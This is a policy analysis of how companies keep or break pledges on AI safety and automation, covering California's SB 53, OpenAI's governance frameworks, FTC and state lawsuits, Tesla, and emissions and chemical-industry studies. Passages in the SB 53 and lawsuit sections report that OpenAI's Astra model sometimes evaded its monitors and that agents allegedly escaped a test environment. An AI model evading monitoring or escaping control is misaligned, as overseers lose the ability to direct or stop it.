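Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state had required this. Audits could reveal the kind of breach that an attorney general in California may not learn about unless an employee reports it or something goes wrong. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits of whether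 developers follow their frameworks. Unless a standard emerges by 2028, two auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions.

The courts may also weaken these laws. Elon Musk's AI company is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that this violates its right to free speech. It lost its first attempt to block the law and has appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undo other disclosure laws too. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, has joined a brief defending AB 2013.

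### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most detailed public allegation under SB 53 concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published it in May 2026 as its framework under the law, and describes three tiers of risk in it. For cyberattacks, a tier 1 model gives an attacker little more help than public sources do, and tier 3 closely matches the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

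In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It pointed to the safety reports it publishes with its models and said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

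That answer is fairly convincing for cyberattacks. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, so a reader could work out the unstated tier.

It is much less convincing for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The Preparedness Framework has no category for this risk, and the missing tier could matter. One sign of a tier 2 model is that it can reliably evade monitoring, including of its written reasoning. OpenAI's tests had found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors.

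OpenAI's wording gives it some protection. The company promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth type of risk. Fortune describes three tiers in every category, which makes the pledge sound firmer than it is.

However, SB 53 separately requires a large developer releasing a new model to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, and of their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control and left out the result, it may have broken this rule. If it made no such assessment, it would have to explain why one was not appropriate or practicable for the most dangerous model it had ever released. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

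The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether a High cyber rating alone required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the Preparedness Framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune reported. OpenAI had tried to clarify its intention in that model's safety report. A company that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from unclear wording, at least until a court decides what the rules mean.

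No court has ruled on either allegation. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November, but the state says it is acting over the Hugging Face hack. The lawsuit's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. However, the Unfair Competition Law allows prosecutors to rely on breaches of other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case.

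### When a pledge misleads the public

Deception law covers many more companies than SB 53 does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that would affect their choices. It does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Consumers cannot sue under this federal law, but they can sue under similar laws in most states.

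The FTC has often acted against companies that broke their published promises, particularly about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information that the company had told users they could keep private. Facebook accepted an order to stop and paid no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A company may therefore pay very little for a broken promise until it repeats the offence.

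The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make claims about automation without evidence. DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the software performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

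In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of deception, so these demands are evidence only that it can look at records outsiders cannot see.

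California has gone further by suing OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face hack that its AI agents had escaped from the test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

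California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the hack.

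Such an order could affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. The ordinary penalties could also add up, because courts may count violations by the number of people a company misled. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would cost as much as one maximum penalty under SB 53.

Executives can be sued too. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's deceptive practices law (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The case is about harm from ChatGPT rather than OpenAI's safety framework. But the Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable, which might worry a chief executive more than a fine on the company would.

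### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's case over Tesla's product names illustrates what deception law can achieve and how slowly it works. In July 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The cars could not drive themselves at the time, and drivers had to supervise them constantly. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers this, and that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting.

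An administrative judge ruled against Tesla and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the finding but shelved the suspension of the manufacturing licence. It gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing or have its sales licence suspended. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving", and now stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had done enough to avoid the suspension. Tesla still went to court to overturn the finding.

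The DMV took about three and a half years to get a decision. By then, Tesla had been using one of the names for ten years and the other for nine. The case also did not require Tesla to deliver a self-driving car by any particular date. Deception law can make a company change its claims about a product but rarely makes it build what it described.

Buyers who want their money back have to sue for it themselves. In one such case, Tesla argued in 2022 that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". That defence is reasonable for a missed date but weaker for Tesla's 2016 claim that every car it was making already had the hardware for full self-driving, because that claim was about the present. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed groups of California buyers to sue together over the hardware claim.

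A company's promises can also become evidence after an accident. That same month, a Florida jury decided that Tesla should pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and looked away from the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

### What investors have to prove

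Investors who lose money after a missed deadline often sue, but the law protects companies in two important ways.

The first is puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A court can check a company's claim that its robots complete 90% of orders without human help, but not a claim that the robots are "revolutionary" or that its approach to safety is "industry-leading".

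The second is a 1995 federal law that protects forward-looking statements, such as plans, targets and predictions. A company is generally safe if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

Tesla benefited from this law in *Wochos v. Tesla*, which a federal appeals court decided in January 2021. In May 2017 the company had said it was "on track" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of that year, using a highly automated factory. It did not reach that rate until the end of June 2018, about 1.75 times as long as planned. Before then, Musk admitted that Tesla had automated too much. Shareholders alleged that he had known the target was impossible because the automated production line was far behind schedule and employees had warned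 him.

The court ruled for Tesla. It treated the target as a plan for the future, and "on track" as a restatement of Tesla's belief that the plan was achievable. The shareholders would have needed a false statement about a specific fact, such as a claim that Tesla had already installed a machine when it had not. Tesla had also warned investors about the risks of starting production.

The ruling makes it very hard for investors to enforce most pledges with deadlines. It also gives companies a reason to put careful warnings in their filings while their executives speak more freely elsewhere, so the warnings are often a more reliable guide to whether a deadline is realistic.

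The protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic will therefore have to be more careful with predictions in its offering documents than an established public company would. Investors who sue over those documents also generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

Claims about what a machine already does have no such protection. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, settled a case against Presto Automation, which had claimed that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that most orders still needed human help. Presto paid no fine, partly because it was in financial trouble. Investors who relied on a claim like this might never have recovered their money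 even if they had won in court.

### The port contract and GM's assurance

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have one of the clearest enforceable limits on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024, and automation was one of the main issues. In February 2025, its members approved a six-year contract with the port employers that runs until 30 September 2030.

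The employers agreed not to build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment during the contract. They can introduce other new technology, but first they must agree with the union on staffing and worker protections. If the two sides cannot agree, the question can go to arbitration. According to press accounts, employers who install certain semi-automated cranes must also add dockworkers.

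To enforce these terms, the union has to show only that an employer broke them, not that the employer meant to mislead anyone or that a worker relied on the promise. The union can take the dispute to arbitration and ask a federal court to enforce the arbitrator's decision. It can also use a suspected breach as leverage. In June 2024, under the previous contract, it called off national talks because it believed an automatic gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, was processing lorries without its members.

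The limit is narrower than the union's slogans suggest. "Fully automated" means that no human is involved, so a crane that mostly runs itself but has a remote operator may be allowed. Employers can also ask to remove the limit when the contract expires in 2030, so a 25-year-old dockworker cannot count on it for a whole career.

Workers with only a company's assurance are in a much weaker position. In the 1980s General Motors asked Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, for tax reductions on its Willow Run factory and spoke of the jobs the investment would support. When GM decided in 1992 to move the work to Texas, the township sued. A judge ordered GM to keep production at Willow Run, but an appeals court reversed the order in *Charter Township of Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993), and the factory closed. The appeals court found that GM had expressed hopes and expectations rather than made a promise,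 and that a company is not necessarily bound by puffery it uses to seek a tax reduction.

The township gave up tax revenue in return for GM's assurance and still lost. Amazon's warehouse workers, who gave nothing specific in return for its assurances about robots, would probably have an even weaker case. A local government that wants jobs in exchange for tax reductions should write down the number of jobs, the end date and how much the company must repay if it leaves. Many now do this with clawback clauses.

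### Whether enforcement makes pledges vaguer

One objection to all these laws is that companies will promise less, or more vaguely, if someone can punish them for breaking their word. OpenAI published one safety framework before SB 53 took effect and another afterwards, so comparing the two is a useful test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes from the first, including its promise to publish test results.

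| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control |
| Rating models | "We will release information" about tests in each tracked category | Uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" |
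| Releasing a dangerous model | Not until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Much the same |
| Developing a dangerous model | "Halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards | No equivalent halt among its safety measures |

The objection is therefore partly right. OpenAI's newer document covers more risks, but it is less firm about ratings and contains no promise to stop development. Much of it describes what OpenAI currently does, while the older document more often states what OpenAI will do. OpenAI says that it designed the new framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that its own practices sometimes go further.

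OpenAI has not withdrawn the stronger promises in its Preparedness Framework, but it names the newer document as its framework under SB 53, which makes the older one harder to enforce. The Midas Project based its February complaint on the Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI can answer such a complaint by saying that the law requires it to comply with a different document. Anthropic also has a California compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still applies to everything these companies publish, including the voluntary documents.

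SB 53 may not have caused the softer wording. The new framework also has to satisfy European rules, which probably explains why it covers manipulation. Competition can also lead companies to make their pledges vaguer, even when nobody can enforce them. OpenAI added an exit clause for competition in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic had widened its own exit clause six months earlier.

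A cautious legal document can also be more informative than a bold voluntary one, because it contains what the company's lawyers are confident the company can do. When a company has both, the difference between them is a rough measure of how much of the voluntary pledge the company is unwilling to guarantee.

The port contract suggests that enforceable promises can be specific. Its limit on automation has a definition, an end date and a procedure for disputes, because the union could refuse to sign until it was satisfied with the wording. Under SB 53, the company writes its framework alone, without needing approval from the attorney general or the public. Lawmakers could make these frameworks more specific by setting some of the wording themselves, for instance by requiring a published rating for every model in every category of risk.

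## What predicts whether a voluntary pledge is kept

Few companies that make pledges about automation have signed anything like the port contract, and few fall under a law like SB 53, so most will keep a pledge only if they have reasons of their own. Too few automation pledges exist to test statistically which reasons matter, but researchers have followed thousands of companies that made voluntary promises about pollution. Like companies that make automation pledges, those companies usually chose their own targets, reported their own progress and paid no fine if they fell short.

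### What happened to 1,041 emissions targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported those targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from businesses. On average, the companies aimed to cut emissions by about 24%.

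| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Lapsed | 320 | 30.7% |

A target lapsed if the company stopped reporting on it before giving a final result. The base rate depends heavily on how these companies are counted. Leaving them out gives 88% (633 ÷ 721), while counting them all as failures gives 61% (633 ÷ 1,041). Jiang and colleagues could check some of them, because companies that had promised to cut their total emissions to a certain level often went on publishing those emissions. Of the companies checked, 63% had missed the target. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reports that the check covered 117 companies. If 63% of all 320 companies with lapsed targets missed them, about 118 met their targets without reporting it, and the base rate is (633 + 118) ÷ 1,041, or 72%.

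That figure may still be too high. The companies graded themselves, and the study left out any that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether. Companies with 2020 targets also had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP.

Companies whose targets lapsed were more likely to have been behind schedule, though some lapses were innocent, since a company might have replaced its 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Only 15% of the companies with lapsed targets stopped reporting on their targets in 2020 itself, so the pandemic explains few of the lapses.

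Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, a widely available summary of the study, reverses the results. It reports that 88 companies hit their targets and 633 failed, which would make the base rate 8%. The researchers' post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, confirms that 88 companies failed.

### The price of missing a target

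The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and none of the companies issued a press release about missing its target. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Of those reports, 26 acknowledged the miss, but only 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed".

Investors and rating agencies hardly reacted either. The researchers found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was the rating firm MSCI, which gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

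However, companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after they announced the targets, though their share prices did not. The media covered the announcements of 89 companies but the results of only 51. A company could therefore benefit from setting a target without losing anything if it missed it. This is strong evidence against the idea that reputation alone makes companies keep their promises, at least when few people check the results.

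The three companies that did get bad press, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted missing their targets. Over about twelve trading days around the news, FedEx's shares did 4.2% worse than expected given the market's movements, and Kraft Heinz's did 5.8% worse. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two companies and other news could have moved their shares. But if the pattern is real, investors punished companies for admitting they had missed their targets and didn't punish those that kept quiet.

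Companies let their targets lapse more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure (256 of 750, or 34%) than elsewhere (64 of 291, or 22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that a company under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in countries without such laws may report success more loosely. Countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the laws caused the lapses. A law can require a company to publish its emissions without requiring it to report the result of every target. A legislature that wants to prevent lapses needs to require a final result for every target, including those the company has withdrawn.

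Outside attention may help more. Targets lapsed less often at companies whose emissions the media covered heavily, and in countries with a freer press. Some of this could be reverse causation, because companies that are doing well have more reason to invite coverage.

Companies also seem less likely to keep pledges that cost more to meet. The energy industry had only two outright failures, but 39% of its companies let their targets lapse, the highest share of any industry. Health care, finance, property and information technology, which emit much less, had the highest success rates.

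Newer targets follow a similar pattern. Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, examined companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Among those with a target for their direct emissions, 58% reported emissions no lower in 2025 than in 2021. For emissions from purchased electricity, which a company can often reduce on paper by buying renewable power or certificates, the share was 40%. In a poll of sustainability executives, 55% said that cost, return on investment or competing uses of capital might make their companies change or delay a target, more than chose any other reason. A company whose emissions haven't fallen may still meet its target, but it has left most of the work until later.

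### Does joining a voluntary programme change anything?

A company may meet a target it would have reached anyway, so researchers test whether promises change behaviour by comparing companies that join voluntary environmental programmes with companies that do not.

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) combined nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programs, covering more than 30,000 firms. They found that non-participants improved their environmental performance 7.7% more than participants. When participants monitored themselves, the gap was 24%, Environmental Protection reported in *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*. Darnall blamed weak goals and the lack of outside oversight, which let some companies take credit for joining without doing the work.

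These figures don't prove that joining makes a company worse. Participants may have been worse to begin with, because a company with a poor record has more to gain from a programme that improves its image. Researchers have studied this selection effect most closely in Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association.

The association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member has to take part. The program's codes originally listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress. In the program's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

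King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal records to track toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sector, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

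King and Lenox then used a second method, which compares each company with itself over time and so removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that Responsible Care probably had no positive effect, but were cautious about saying it had done harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that few plants changed their membership status during the study, so the second method had few changes to compare.

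The study used conditions at a company's other plants, which should affect whether the company joins the programme but not how much a particular plant pollutes. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. In the final estimate, published in 2013, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always be true.

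King and Lenox suggest that joining can make a plant dirtier because membership makes good and bad companies look alike, which takes pressure off the bad ones. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme, which is consistent with this explanation.

Responsible Care's record looks better on safety than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method and found that membership reduced accidents. Accidents are sudden, public and expensive for the company, so members had more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes. The American Chemistry Council, which runs the programme, reports that members' employee safety record in 2024 was more than four times better than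 the average for US manufacturing. That comparison has the same selection problem, because it doesn't separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins.

### When outside checks help

The association made third-party certification mandatory for Responsible Care from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. These results suggest that self-monitoring was not the program's main weakness.

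A likely reason is that the codes prescribed management practices rather than pollution levels. An auditor could confirm that a plant had a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste was growing. AI labs' new external auditors could have the same problem if they check that a lab has safety controls but don't test whether the controls work.

Certification worked better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also requires independent verification. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of US factories, Michael Toffel found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than average, and that they improved further after adopting it. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more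 rigorous internal rules did more for the environment. Outside checks therefore seem useful as part of a well-designed programme, but they don't make up for poor design.

Pledges can also look more effective than they are because of which companies make them. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) studied 1,972 large companies and found that the number with a long-term net zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Companies that already managed climate issues well were more likely to set one. The paper compared companies that set a target with similar companies that had not, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Most estimates pointed to small reductions but were too imprecise to confirm them. Companies had often begun to improve some of their more demanding management practices shortly before announcing the target, which suggests that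 a pledge can be a sign of change already under way.

Even successful programmes tend to have modest effects. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, summarises case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan in which effects ranged from zero to 28%. The energy and climate programmes all achieved less than 10%, typically about 5%.

### A game between two rivals

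Competition can make a company break a pledge it would gladly have kept if its rivals had kept theirs. A simple game shows why. Suppose companies A and B have each pledged to hold back a new product until it is safe. Each can keep its pledge or race to release the product first. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
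| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if they both held back. This can happen even if both were sincere when they made the pledge.

Now suppose that someone can inspect the companies and fine any that race. If *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the fine, a company that races expects to lose *pF*. Racing then pays 4 − *pF* if the other company holds back and 1 − *pF* if it races. Comparing these with 3 and 0 gives the same condition both times:

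a company holds back if *pF* > 1

| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Both race |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | Both race |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Both race |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | Both hold back |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | Both hold back |

Verification and sanctions therefore work only together, because a company has nothing to fear unless a breach can be both detected and punished. This may be another reason certification did so little for Responsible Care, since it raised the chance of detection but did not necessarily lead to a penalty. The companies with emissions targets faced little risk of either exposure or punishment.

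Denmark combined the two in the 1990s. It refunded almost all of certain green taxes to energy-intensive companies that signed efficiency agreements. The companies had to complete verified energy audits and carry out the measures that met a set payback test. Any that failed to do so had to return the whole refund. According to Resources, studies found that the agreements reduced energy use or emissions by 2% to 8%, though the upper figure comes from a small sample.

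The American nuclear industry is a more impressive example. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who found that the industry's own safety body had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The safety body was backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant. Twice it gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The penalty needed to deter a company from racing depends on how much it can gain by racing. If racing alone pays 10 instead of 4, a company whose rival holds back will race unless the expected penalty is more than 7. If the rival is already racing, an expected penalty of 1 is still enough to keep the company out. An expected penalty of 2 would therefore stop a company from joining a race but not from starting one. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation looks small, since a leading AI lab could earn far more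 by releasing a model early.

The inspector may also wrongly fine companies that hold back. If the chance of this is *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. If the inspector fines companies at random, *p* equals *q*, and no fine, however large, gives them a reason to hold back.

Rivals can also punish each other without a regulator if they expect to keep competing. Let *d* be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. If both hold back in every round, each gets a total worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) today. If A races and B responds by racing from the next round on, A gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Holding back is worth more if *d* is above 1/3, so even a moderately patient company keeps its pledge. But if B needs two rounds to notice, A gets 4 twice and *d* has to be above about 0.58, so only more patient companies keep their pledges.

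This version of the game describes pledges to limit automation better than pledges to launch by a certain date. A rival's progress gives a company a reason to release a product early, which can mean breaking a limit, but it also gives a company a reason to open its driverless taxi service on time, as it pledged. Real companies can also misjudge their rivals. If A wrongly believes that B is racing secretly, A may race as well, so companies that intend to keep a limit have another reason to let outsiders check that they are keeping it.

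### Pledges made to avoid a law

Companies sometimes make a pledge because they fear that a government will otherwise pass a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens can lobby for strict regulation, but organising takes time and money. If companies voluntarily cut pollution enough, a law would add too little benefit to justify lobbying for it. Companies therefore do just enough to prevent the lobbying, which is less than the law would have required.

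The theory predicts that companies will do more when the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on toxic releases in US states and found that releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They also argue that citizens can benefit when a pledge forestalls a law, because citizens get some improvement without campaigning for it.

A 1998 pledge by European carmakers is a good test. Their trade association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% less than in 1995, when the average for all new cars was about 186 grams. The Commission had warned that it might legislate if the industry fell short.

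The average for all new cars in 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut. The threat of a law produced a pledge and some progress, but it didn't get the pledge kept. One weakness was that the pledge covered the association as a whole, so a company that made heavy, powerful cars could leave the cuts to its competitors, and nobody could fine it.

In 2009 the European Union adopted a binding rule that set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target. The full penalty was €95 per car sold for every gram over the target, with lower rates for the first three grams until 2018. At the full rate, a company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by five grams would owe €475 million.

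The industry's average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the rule applied in full, and reached about 120 grams in 2015. It fell by about 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008 and by almost 5 grams a year from 2008 to 2015. A recession, changes in fuel prices and new taxes on polluting cars also encouraged people to buy more efficient ones, so the rule explains only part of the drop.

Much of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The official average fell from about 170 grams to 120 over those years, a drop of 29%. That implies a fall on the road from about 185 grams to 170, or 8%. Manufacturers faced a large fine for missing the target, but only the test result counted, so they had good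 reason to design cars that did well in the test.

The voluntary agreement may also have delayed regulation, as the braking pledge probably did in the United States. Fourteen years passed between ACEA's promise and the first year of the binding targets. Nobody knows whether the EU would have agreed on a law sooner without the agreement.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because companies that promise under threat mainly want the threat to go away. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

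### The cases side by side

The table below applies these ideas to pledges about vehicles, warehouses and AI. The ratings are rough judgements about the period when each pledge came due or the company changed it. Under competition, "for" means rivals gave the company a reason to keep its pledge, and "against" means they gave it a reason not to.

| Pledge | Verifiability | Cost of keeping it | Competition | Legal pressure | Outcome |
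|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 carmakers: automatic braking on light vehicles | High | Low | Neutral | High | All 20 kept it |
| Waymo: open in Miami in 2026 | High | Medium | For | Low | Kept |
| Ford, GM, Waymo, Aurora: first dates for driverless services | High | High | For | Low | All four missed |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis in 2020 | High | High | For | Low | Overdue |
| Amazon: halve its injury rate by 2025 | High | Medium | Against | Medium | Kept in part |
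| Amazon: robots will not replace its workers | Low | Medium | Against | Low | Impossible to test |
| 16 AI companies: White House commitments | Mostly low | Mixed | Mixed | Low | Public evidence for 52% of steps |
| 16 AI companies: publish a safety framework | High | Low | Neutral | Low | Nine kept it on time |
| OpenAI: 20% of its compute for alignment | Low | High | Against | Low | Weakened before it was tested |
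| OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model | Low | Medium | Against | Low | Kept, on a lenient reading |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | Low | High | Against | Low | Openly dropped |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Medium | Medium | Against | Low | Openly dropped |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Medium | Medium | Against | Government pressed it to give way | Kept |

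The clearest pattern is that companies are more likely to keep pledges that cost them less. Companies kept none of the seven pledges in the high-cost rows as first made, while all 20 carmakers kept a low-cost one. Low cost doesn't guarantee that a pledge will be kept, though. Seven of the 16 AI companies failed to publish a finished safety framework on time, even though the work would have taken a few people a few weeks. Some of those seven were not developing the most advanced models and may have expected few people to notice the missed deadline.

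Hindsight can bias the cost ratings, however. Driverless cars look extremely difficult now that Ford, GM and others have missed their dates, but in 2016 many executives thought the hardest work was nearly over. An assessor has to rate the cost of a new pledge without knowing how it will turn out. It helps to check whether anyone has already done what the pledge promises at the same scale, as was the case for automatic braking in 2016 and for Waymo's service when the company promised to open in Miami.

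In this table, verifiability is a poor predictor of whether a pledge is kept. Anyone could see whether a driverless service had opened, yet companies repeatedly missed their launch dates. Verifiability has more influence on how a pledge fails. The easily checked pledges failed publicly, against a stated date and number. Of the four single-company pledges that outsiders could hardly check, two were weakened or dropped, one is impossible to grade, and the grade of the fourth depends on how one reads the wording.

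Competition gave companies a reason to keep pledges about pace and to drop pledges about limits, as the game suggests. Despite that incentive, carmakers could not launch driverless services in time. Among AI labs, Anthropic and Google both mentioned rivals or global competition when they dropped their limits. The main exception is Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon, which matters a lot because there are so few cases.

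The effect of legal pressure is even harder to judge, because only the braking pledge came with a strong prospect of regulation. Carmakers faced the threat of a law in both cases, but they kept the braking pledge and missed ACEA's. The braking pledge was also cheaper, and each company had its own published figure.

The table offers little evidence that some companies are generally more reliable than others. Tesla, Ford and GM kept the braking pledge but missed their driverless dates, and Anthropic kept one limit but dropped another. This doesn't contradict Short and Toffel, who compared companies that had made the same kind of promise. A company's record is probably most useful for predicting whether it will keep similar pledges.

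### Why these patterns are uncertain

The biggest problem is that pledges that demand little of a company are also easy to check. Fitting brakes and publishing a document demand little and are visible, while OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause demanded a lot and were hard to check from outside. If companies keep the first kind more often, the reason could be either the lighter burden or the easier checking.

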